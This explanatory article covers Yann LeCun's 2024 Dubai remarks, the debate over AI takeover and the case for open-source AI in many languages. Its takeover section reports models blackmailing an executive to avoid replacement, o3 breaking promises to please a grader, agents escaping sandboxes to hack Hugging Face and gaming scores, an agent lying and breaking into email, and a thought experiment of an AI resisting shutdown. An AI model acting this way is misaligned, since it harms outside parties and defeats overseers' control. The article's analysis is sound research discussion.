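# Yann LeCun at the 2024 World Governments Summit in Dubai

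## The Dubai sessions, the record of them and the press coverage

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. On 13 February 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Facebook's owner, Meta, he gave two onstage interviews at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Across these and an interview that TIME magazine published the same day, he said that AI will not take over from people, that the world needs open-source AI to serve its many languages and cultures, and that human-level AI will require something other than the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT.

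According to his summit speaker page, *Dr. Yann LeCun* (2024), LeCun worked at AT&T and NEC before joining New York University in 2003 and Meta in 2013, where he was the founding director of the company's research laboratory, FAIR. By 2024 he and his fellow laureates, Hinton and Bengio, disagreed publicly about the dangers of the field they had helped to found. According to Longterm Wiki, Hinton and Bengio had turned to advocacy for AI safety, while LeCun remained one of the best-known sceptics. He announced his departure from Meta in November 2025. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, identifies him as executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

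### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are numerical settings that determine what the model produces.

Human-level AI means AI that matches people across the range of things they can do. Many researchers and companies call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). LeCun told TIME that he hates the term because he thinks human intelligence is not general either. Definitions vary widely. *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), a UAE Government white paper about one of the summit's roundtables, defines "general AI" in its glossary as a machine that can perform any intellectual, physical and even emotional task a human being could.

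An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In debates about AI, the scenario is usually AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's wishes.

LeCun uses "open-source AI" to mean models whose weights anyone can download and adapt. Stricter definitions also require the training data and code. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model, while Google and OpenAI offered their strongest models only through online interfaces. People usually adapt open models by fine-tuning them, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data to suit a language, a task or a group of users.

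### The programme

The United Arab Emirates has hosted the World Governments Summit every year since 2013. The 2024 meeting ran from 12 to 14 February and drew more than 10,000 people, according to Microsoft's *AI innovation takes center stage at the World Governments Summit 2024* (2024).

LeCun's first session, "Will AI Lead Us to Our End?", ran from 09:20 to 09:40 on 13 February in the plenary hall. Nate Lanxon, Bloomberg's global technology editor, moderated. From 10:40 to 11:10, in a different hall, LeCun spoke with Saqr Bin Ghalib, executive director of the UAE's AI Office. The World Governments Summit's page for that session, *A Conversation with Yann LeCun* (2024), has the subtitle "AI: Lifeline or Landmine?" and no description.

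The organisers also listed him for two roundtables. The World Governments Summit's *Reimagining the State* (2024), held at 17:00 the same day, dealt with AI in government and public services, and its listed speakers included the former British prime minister Tony Blair. The other roundtable, on responsible AI, took place on 14 February and lasted two and a half hours. One version of the World Governments Summit's page for it, *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable*, lists LeCun, but another does not. The UAE Government later named him among the delegates in its white paper, so he probably took part.

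### What LeCun said onstage

No transcript or recording of either conversation seems to be publicly available. The account of them comes from a report of the plenary session by WAM, the UAE's state news agency, and a few quotations in an article that the Observer, an American news site, published on 15 February.

Gulf Today (2024) carried the WAM report in full. The report opens with LeCun's statement that AI will not replace humans any time soon in managing, analysing and leading social and economic activity. He said scientists still need a lot of time to build anything that rivals the human mind, and that for now AI's cognitive abilities are less sophisticated than those of cats and dogs. He added that AI systems lack the mind's capacity for planning, as well as the speed and accuracy to analyse and manage complex issues.

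WAM paraphrased all of these remarks and quoted none directly. Those about planning and animals fit what LeCun told TIME a few weeks earlier. Other phrases, such as "administrative" capabilities and "temporal accuracy", have no counterpart in that interview, and a reporter or translator may have supplied them. The opening statement, that LeCun expects no AI managers soon, is narrower than the session's title. It does not address whether a far more capable system, built later, would try to take control, and WAM reported no direct answer to that question.

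The report then takes an unexpected turn. WAM attributed to LeCun a warning about existential threats, a danger he had dismissed for years. The wording closely follows the organisers' own description of the session, on the page of the World Governments Summit's *Will AI Lead Us to Our End?* (2024):

| Organisers' description | WAM report |
|---|---|
| "the dual-edged potential of the latest technological revolution" | "the potential of the recent technological revolution as a double-edged sword" |
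| "poses existential threats" | "the possibility of genuine existential threats" |
| "could lead to dire consequences for the world" | "may lead to dire global consequences" |

Both texts even use the verb "exploring", which describes what the session will do in the organisers' version and what LeCun did in WAM's. The reporter most likely worked the advance description into the story. LeCun may have said something milder that made this seem fair, since he conceded to TIME that there are "millions of ways" to build AI that would be bad or dangerous. But the passage is poor evidence that he warned of existential threats in Dubai, especially since TIME published his case against the idea of such threats that same day.

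WAM ended its account of LeCun's remarks with a call for safer and more effective AI systems, on the grounds that AI will be part of the infrastructure of communications networks and the internet, and that it is involved in running phones, laptops and various modes of transport. WAM's report does not mention open source.

The direct quotations come from the Observer article, part of which survives in the climateerinvest (2024) blog post *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*. "We are really far from human-level intelligence," LeCun said in what the Observer called an onstage interview at the summit. He then addressed stories that an LLM could give someone instructions for making a chemical or biological weapon. "That turns out to be false," he said, arguing that the models learn from public data and "can't really invent anything, at least today". He allowed that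 future systems might be smart enough to give more useful information than a search engine. The Observer also quoted his comparison between the connections in a cat's brain and the parameters of the largest LLMs, which are similar in number.

The extract doesn't show whether LeCun was speaking to Lanxon or Bin Ghalib. If it was Lanxon, nothing remains of the longer conversation.

The UAE Government's white paper on the roundtable of 14 February is a useful supplement but needs careful reading. Bin Ghalib's AI Office produced and published it in January 2025, and it attributes almost every remark to "delegates" or "the Assembly". Some passages nonetheless sound very much like LeCun. Delegates complained that current LLMs hallucinate (produce false statements), cannot reason or plan, and lack a persistent memory, common sense and an understanding of the physical world. He had given TIME nearly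 the same list. Delegates also predicted that people would reach the digital world through AI assistants instead of search engines, and the paper mentions a change in "our 'digital die'", presumably a slip for "diet". LeCun had told TIME that AI systems would mediate people's "entire information diet".

The white paper also has a long passage on Linux, the open-source operating system. Delegates pointed out that the internet, mobile phone towers, Android phones and many cars run on Linux, that the system is safe and reliable without strict regulation, and that AI could develop the same way if it becomes basic infrastructure. These examples are close to those in WAM's puzzling final passage, which mentions communications networks, the internet, phones and transport. LeCun may well have used the Linux comparison in the plenary hall the day before, and the WAM reporter may have kept the examples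 but left out the point about open source. This is a guess, since other delegates, among them Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels, could equally have raised Linux at the roundtable.

Of LeCun's three claims, the one about the limits of current AI is the best documented in the record of the onstage interviews. The record includes his statement that AI will not replace people soon, but not his reasons for thinking that a highly capable AI would not want to replace them. The TIME interview is the main source from that week for those reasons and for his case for open source in his own words.

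### The TIME interview

On Sunday 11 February, the evening before the summit opened, TIME gave LeCun one of four TIME100 Impact Awards for influence on AI at a ceremony in Dubai's Museum of the Future. TIME reporter Billy Perrigo had interviewed him ahead of the ceremony, on 26 January, and the magazine published the conversation on 13 February, condensed and edited for clarity. The interview is therefore a source for LeCun's views shortly before the summit rather than for what he said there.

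LeCun's interview with Perrigo is the fullest statement of his views from that week. He said LLMs are useful, "but they are not a path towards human-level intelligence", and that machines would first have to learn how the physical world works. He favored open source because he expected AI assistants to become the repository of all human knowledge, and thought it unacceptable for people of so many languages and cultures to depend on a closed, proprietary system for it. He argued that the idea that AI poses an existential risk rested on the fallacy that an intelligent system must want control.

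Perrigo pressed him on several of these points. When he asked whether bad actors might misuse openly released models, LeCun cited a new report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which in his summary had found that current systems do not make it easier to devise a bioweapon. He added that "future systems are a different story", and favoured releasing those widely so that well-meaning users stay ahead of malicious ones. He made the same argument about current systems to the Observer in Dubai.

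### The immediate reception

Most of the coverage reprinted WAM's report. The Indian agency ANI distributed it on the evening of 13 February, and Indian sites ran it, including Lokmat Times and LatestLY, both under the title *AI will not replace humans any time soon* (2024). The Sindh Courier (2024) published it in Pakistan and put the cats and dogs at the top. These articles all come from one source, so their number doesn't make the account more reliable.

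Khaleej Times (2024), a Dubai newspaper, included LeCun's remarks in a story about a survey in which 52 per cent of employees in the UAE said they would prefer an AI colleague to a human one. It used the remarks to reassure readers that AI would not replace people soon. It also presented several sentences as direct quotations from LeCun, but they match the WAM agency's paraphrase almost word for word, so it is safer not to quote them as his.

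*How do we make sure AI has the human touch?* (2024), an editorial about AI at the summit in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, does not mention LeCun. It features Huang, who urged every country to build "sovereign AI", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman told the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, that the world would need "some sort of global system, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency" for the most powerful AI systems. That agency inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The editorial describes international agreement as desirable but hard to reach, and recommends that national governments act in the meantime, for instance by auditing AI systems and setting up protected environments in which to test them. Altman's proposal implies that some AI systems will be dangerous enough to need international supervision, whereas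 LeCun had told TIME that the case for regulating LLMs as dangerous was "just not true", at least of the models that existed then.

Few people seem to have responded to the sessions themselves. The futurist Mark van Rijmenam did, in *Why Your House Cat May Be the True AI Overlord*, an undated post on The Digital Speaker prompted by the Observer article. He welcomed LeCun's remarks as "a refreshing dose of reality" and did not test them.

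The most critical response came from Perrigo, who wrote about the interview rather than the sessions in a newsletter after returning from Dubai. He observed that open release had benefited Meta commercially by winning over software developers, helping the company attract talent and putting pressure on its rivals. He called himself agnostic on existential risk, but he thought it sensible to expect strange results because AI companies were about to train systems with 10 or 100 times more computing power than the best of the day. An AI did not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, he wrote, since a stupid one could do enough harm if people deployed it badly. He then reprinted the part of the interview he most wanted readers to see, in which he and LeCun argued over whether intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

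## Whether AI would try to take over

LeCun told TIME that even a far more capable AI would leave people in charge. He argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which are not social, lack it. He said that AI systems have only the goals people give them, and that nobody would build a domineering system because doing so would be stupid and nobody would buy it. He also said that progress will be gradual, so engineers can improve the safeguards along the way.

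People who fear a takeover mostly agree with LeCun that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. They disagree with him about whether a takeover requires such a wish, and about how much control people have over the goals an AI system ends up with.

### Intelligence and dominance

LeCun used humans as his evidence. He said the smartest people do not want to dominate the others, and he counted himself among the good problem-solvers who have no desire to be anyone's boss. Perrigo replied that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. Both can be right, since the typical clever person may not want power even if the people who get it do. If companies and governments build many AI systems, a takeover would need only a few that seek control and are able to get it, so the typical system is a poor guide to the risk.

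When LeCun brought up orangutans, Perrigo pointed out that humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. LeCun moved on to goals without answering. The point deserved an answer because "dominance" can mean rank within a group or control over what happens to others. LeCun's evolutionary account explains why humans care about rank, but humans gained control over orangutans by clearing forests for timber and farmland, not by wanting to outrank them. An AI system could likewise lack any social drive and still push people aside while doing something else.

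Hinton also separates intelligence from motive but reaches the opposite conclusion. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). If intelligence does not make a system hostile, it does not make it friendly either, so the dispute is about where the system's goals come from.

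### Power as a means to other goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. The argument from instrumental goals is that a system can seek power without any drive to dominate. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI that people ask to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Suppose this system always picks the plan it predicts is most likely to succeed. It has a plan with a 90 per cent chance of working if it can keep running for several years, but it predicts a 20 per cent chance that people will switch it off before then. Its chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it can stop people from switching it off, the figure rises to 90 per cent. Control over power stations might raise it further. The reasoning doesn't depend on these invented numbers. The system would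 pick plans in which it stays on and gains power even though nobody gave it a wish to survive or rule, and it would do the same if its task were to cure a disease.

The argument assumes that the system can plan far ahead, foresee that people might switch it off, and find some means of preventing it. It also assumes that the system's objective gives too little weight to people's wish to stay in charge. In early 2024 LeCun could reasonably object that language models did not meet the planning assumption. He told TIME that they could not plan anything other than what they had been trained on. That objection applies to the systems of the time and is less reassuring about the more capable ones he hopes to build.

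Hinton acknowledged that greater intelligence might help. A moderately clever system asked to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, since they produce it. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But it would also have to care about what they wanted, and in Hinton's view present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have. He thought that even a benevolent system might often take control, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

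LeCun told TIME in general terms that engineers would design "safety guardrails" through a long and arduous process, but he did not discuss instrumental goals. His proposal, objective-driven AI, would build such limits into the system, which would choose only actions that it predicts will satisfy them.

*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a July 2024 essay by Bengio, explains why he doubts that such limits will hold. Bengio, who mentions many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", writes that people give a system a main goal and an approximate description of what it must not do. This works if the system can easily achieve the goal within those limits. Otherwise, it will search for a way to achieve the goal while satisfying the letter of the limits, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes in a law. A more capable system will find more loopholes. In the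 carbon dioxide example, a rule against disabling the off switch would also have to cover persuading the operators not to use it, or running a copy on another computer.

Bengio's central claim is that nobody currently knows how to make a system at or above human level behave as its developers intend and not turn against people. He thinks the problem could be solved and calls for a massive effort to do so. The lack of a known method does not by itself show that a disaster is likely, so he relies partly on a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. He accepts that such figures are subjective.

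LeCun and Bengio disagree about the burden of proof. LeCun told TIME that the question is whether there is a way that AI will go right, not whether it could go wrong. Engineers usually think about a new machine this way, because they need only one working design. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He also wants to prevent a loss of control anywhere on the planet, which in his view one working design can't ensure, because somebody else may build a different one.

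### Experiments on the goals of AI systems

"We set their goals," LeCun told TIME. Bengio replies that engineers design how a system learns but do not directly design its behaviour. Experiments can show how far that behaviour differs from the goals engineers set.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled a fictional company's email and had an assigned goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

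Nobody had asked the models to protect themselves. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail almost disappeared, which roughly fits the argument from instrumental goals. However, the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and had put the compromising information where the model was sure to read it. Some models also suspected that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated.

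In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how training can shift a model's goals, using OpenAI's o3, which the company had trained partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is a high score will usually behave identically, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore had to create a conflict between the two goals to tell such models apart.

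The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late snapshot of o3 from the same training run, with about 300 attempts in each condition.

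| Snapshot of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports. The researchers also ran a larger set of coding tests using harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model again sided more with the grader as training went on, though on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. When the researchers instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

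These snapshots had received no safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used. Breaking a promise to finish some code is also not the same as seeking power. LeCun could also say that people set the goal because they designed the grader, though it was not the goal they intended. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which pursues high scores will look well behaved wherever a good grader scores it, and that in the extreme case it might try to take control of the scoring.

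### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking exercises. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Some agents that got stuck found weaknesses in software that the sandboxes shared, and used them to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then attacked outside companies to look for solutions to the exercises.

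METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, carried out an independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on all the exercises, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it.

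In an interview with Fortune, LeCun said of the incident, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said such incidents were "totally preventable". He also said he was not worried at all about AI wiping out humanity.

Much of OpenAI's account supports him. The company had given the agents hacking exercises and reduced the usual safeguards. It was not running its monitoring system on these tests, and later calculated that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a follow-up test, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases more than a hundredfold.

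The claim that the agents did exactly as asked is harder to defend. The exercises required them to break into a particular piece of software, not into another company. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the assigned tasks and said no human had directed them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised this. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that it should carry on because the task was impossible and its peers were carrying on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

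LeCun's description works better if "what they've been asked to do" means getting a passing score by any available route. But then the incident seems to closely match Bengio's warning about a hard goal and incomplete limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents stopped working on their own exercise and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This was instrumental behaviour on a small scale, and it did not require anyone to give the agents a desire to dominate.

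It was still a long way from a takeover. The agents got in one another's way, some refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents' efforts to fool the scoring system were also pointless, since OpenAI's version did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

It is not yet clear whether such incidents are "totally preventable". In late September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, and Ma reported that some of them had happened after the company added safeguards in response to the first. LeCun may be right that a competent security team could have stopped them all, but OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, has so far failed to do so despite having strong reason to try.

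### Incentives and the pace of progress

The incident also bears on LeCun's claim that nobody would build or buy a domineering system. OpenAI never intended to sell the internal research model behind most of the attack, so customers had no chance to reject it. Customers might not object to its persistence anyway, since many people who would not want an assistant with an urge to rule will pay for one that keeps working on a hard problem until it succeeds. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

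Bengio also objects that companies do not always make safe products when safety conflicts with profit, as the histories of fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide show. He adds that a small minority of people might deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity. When Perrigo asked what would happen if someone programmed an AI to dominate, LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", which relates to his case for open source.

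LeCun's confidence in gradual progress has changed little since 2024. He told TIME that the "preposterous scenario" is one in which people turn on a gigantic computer and it takes over the world the next minute. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report in Korean, describes him making a similar argument at a discussion in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that AI taking over the world is science fiction, and that because AI advances step by step in many fields, no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

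Few of LeCun's critics base their arguments on the overnight scenario. Bengio imagines a transition that takes months, whereas laws and treaties take years. In his scenario, once AI matches the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would speed up the development of still better systems. The comparison with aircraft also depends on having safety standards in place. Hinton favours similar standards, with independent evaluators testing AI models much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees the safety of medicines.

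Gradual progress helps only if people notice the warnings and act on them. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the agents attacked Hugging Face days later.

### The warnings in Toronto

Paul Christiano made the most alarming public forecast of 2026. He had helped develop the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, had led alignment research at OpenAI, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke in Toronto on the evenings of 9 to 11 November at the AI Safety Foundation's *Hinton Lectures*, which Hinton hosted.

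Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip". He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These are one expert's judgements, and there is no established method for checking them.

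Christiano's definition does not mention a wish to dominate, so LeCun's remarks about clever people and orangutans do not address it. Christiano's main example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in the year. Field reported that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent lied, invented a user to back it up and broke into an email account. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported that Christiano also warned that a more capable system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public.

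Hinton worried about supervision. He compared a human overseeing a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

In Seoul a month earlier, LeCun had said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. The software exception matters because most of the ways an AI agent could gain access, money or computing power involve software, and in the July incident, agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about.

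Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is also sceptical. In an interview published in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term, although he did not call the idea absurd. LeCun told Fortune that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He has interests of his own, as chairman of a company developing an alternative to language models, but the argument can't be settled by looking at either side's motives.

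### Observations that would separate the two readings

LeCun regards the July incident as a failure of security engineering, while Hinton and Christiano regard it as an early sign that AI systems pursue goals in ways people did not intend. On either view, capable agents will escape from a badly built sandbox, so more such escapes would not show which is right.

A better test would give agents impossible tasks in a well-built sandbox, forbid them to leave it and give them an acceptable way to stop. If LeCun is right, the rule-breaking should largely disappear and not return as the models become more capable, but if Hinton and Christiano are right, it should return in new forms. OpenAI has begun to reward its models for reporting broken tasks and stopping safely, so its future tests could provide some evidence.

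Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Gibbs quoted Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice this, and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants. The method of Højmark and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it changes what a model believes about its grader through training rather than through a prompt, which might reveal the test. A model that kept its promises whatever it believed about the grader would be good evidence for LeCun's view that people can set an AI system's goals.

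The clearest evidence against LeCun would be agents that sought power when their task no longer called for it, for example by keeping stolen access after finishing or resisting shutdown. Whether agents' behaviour is getting better or worse also matters. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. If developers can reverse that trend while still improving their models, LeCun's confidence in gradual engineering will look much better founded.

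## Whether open-source AI is needed for many languages and cultures

LeCun worries more about companies controlling AI than about AI taking over. Richardson (2026) reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* that LeCun told a United Nations audience in June 2026 that existential risks were largely invented and that the concrete danger was the concentration of technological power. He sees open-source AI as the remedy, and he argued for it in an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, a little over two weeks before he spoke in Dubai.

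### The argument

LeCun told TIME that people will stop using search engines and ask AI assistants instead, so nearly everything they learn will reach them through AI. He argued that one company's closed system cannot serve the whole world, because people differ in their languages, values and interests. In his view, people everywhere will have to help train the systems, or at least fine-tune them, and they will do so only for "a widely-available open platform". He concluded that the future has to be open source.

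His comparison with Wikipedia supports the point about contributions. He said that no company on the American West Coast could have produced Wikipedia, which works because people all over the world write it. At a session of the World Economic Forum (2024) that September, he proposed a "Wikipedia for AI systems", which anyone could help to train. He described an assistant that a former colleague, Moustapha Cissé, had built on open models to give medical information to people in Senegal, where it is hard to get a doctor's appointment. The assistant had to speak Wolof as well as French. He also said that Meta was working with the Indian government so that future versions of Llama could speak at least India's 22 official languages.

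The comparison with Wikipedia is limited, because anyone can find and correct a mistake in an article, but a contribution to a model's training can't be located among billions of weights. Companies can also get data without donations by collecting public text, licensing archives and paying native speakers. LeCun's point is stronger for material that isn't online. The article *Meta’s Yann LeCun* reports his view that India might not give a technology company a body of knowledge covering all its languages and dialects, but would gladly help train a big open model.

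LeCun also told TIME that people need a variety of assistants "for the same reason we need a diverse press". Newspapers differ because separate editors decide what to print. Assistants built on the same base model might be more like newspapers that reprint the same agency story, as Indian and Pakistani news sites did with WAM's report of LeCun's session. The press can also be diverse without newspapers letting others copy them, and several competing companies with closed models could provide some variety. LeCun responds that there would be too few of these companies. He told the UN that most countries may lack the money or the talent to build their own LLM, according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026).

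### Sovereign AI and Falcon

This argument suited the governments in Dubai. Huang had urged them to build "sovereign AI", by which, The National reported, he meant that a country should own its data and the intelligence it produces. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes his reason, that it "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Huang also had a commercial interest in the idea, because Nvidia sells the chips these projects need.

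Open models make sovereign AI much cheaper. A government that downloads one does not have to pay to train it, though it still has to buy the chips to run it. It can run the model on computers in its own country, so it does not have to send citizens' data abroad, and no foreign company can later withdraw the model or change how it behaves.

The UAE had its own open model, Falcon, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute first released in 2023. Al Olama told the World Economic Forum session that his country was customising Falcon for governments that could not build an LLM themselves. This gives a small, rich country a way to gain influence abroad. He also mentioned Nanda, a Hindi model the UAE had produced. Nanda may be useful to Hindi speakers, but building it in Abu Dhabi does not quite fit the idea that each country should codify its own culture.

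### Knowledge of local languages and cultures

The largest recent test counts against the simple version of LeCun's claim. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school exams and professional and licensing tests. It separates widely documented facts about a place from "region-embedded" knowledge, such as folk practices and local cooking, which appears mainly in local sources. The table gives some of the models' scores on questions in the original language. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

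| Model | Weights | All questions | Region-embedded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | Closed | 79.7% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Closed | 74.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4-31B (Google) | Open | 67.3% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B (Meta) | Open | 54.5% | 45.3% |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | Open | 38.5% | 32.2% |

All four closed models beat every open one. Even Apertus, which was designed for many languages, did badly, although some of its errors may have come from failing to answer in the required format. The largest open models in the test had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest Chinese open models, so the gap between the best closed and open models may be smaller than the test showed. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, also found closed systems ahead of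 the strongest open models it covered.

American companies' closed models therefore have more knowledge of most of these cultures than the open models researchers compared them with. But even the best closed model missed about a quarter of the region-embedded questions. Romanou and colleagues also identified questions that the models as a group answered no better than chance, whether in English or in the original language. These made up 13.6 per cent of the questions about particular regions, and among the countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. The most likely explanation is that the knowledge is missing from the training data, so somebody will have to supply it. This result is the best evidence here for LeCun's view that AI needs contributions from around the world, though it does not show that people would refuse to contribute to a closed company's model.

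Local adaptation helps with language more reliably than with knowledge. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages. A model may answer a question about Greek customs badly in Greek because it does not know the customs or because its Greek is poor. To separate the two, the researchers also used questions with no cultural content. They estimated each model's ability on a scale where

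probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and then calculated

knowledge advantage = (local-language ability − English ability on cultural questions) − (local-language ability − English ability on neutral questions).

Krikri-8B, a Greek adaptation of Llama, scored −0.44 on the neutral comparison, so its odds of a correct answer were about a third lower in Greek than in English. On questions about Greek culture it scored +0.39, so its odds were nearly 50 per cent higher in Greek. Its knowledge advantage, the difference between the two scores, was 0.83. The local language had a positive advantage in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language in Zhang and colleagues' main results, which suggests that many models contain more knowledge about a culture than their poor command of its language reveals.

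All five locally adapted models in the study answered questions about their own culture better in the local language than in English. This knowledge advantage was larger than that of general-purpose models only for the two Greek models and the Polish one, and slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. These figures compare each model with itself in another language, so they don't show whether Krikri answers questions about Greece better than a leading closed model does.

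Chae and colleagues compared national models with a closed American one, GPT-4o, using material such as citizenship tests and school exams. GPT-4o scored 88 per cent on the Korean questions, against 72 per cent for HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. It beat Typhoon, a Thai adaptation of Llama, by 27 percentage points in Thai. The exception was Chinese, where Alibaba's open Qwen2-72B scored 85 per cent and GPT-4o scored 82. These models are now old, and Typhoon was very small. Still, the comparison suggests that a country with a large technology industry can build a model that matches American ones in its own language, but that lightly adapting somebody else's model may not be enough.

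### The maker's values in an open model

A model can contain information about a culture without reflecting that culture's outlook in its answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of five GPT models with national surveys, in which the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later versions' answers closer to those of its people for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but did not remove the Western default. Users can therefore adapt closed models to some extent by naming a country in the prompt, without access to the weights.

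Access to the weights does not guarantee a better result. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models for Indian users, including Nanda, with six general ones. They asked each model ten questions from the World Values Survey and placed the answers on a map of national values. When they asked the questions in their ordinary form, the average American was closer on the map to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was.

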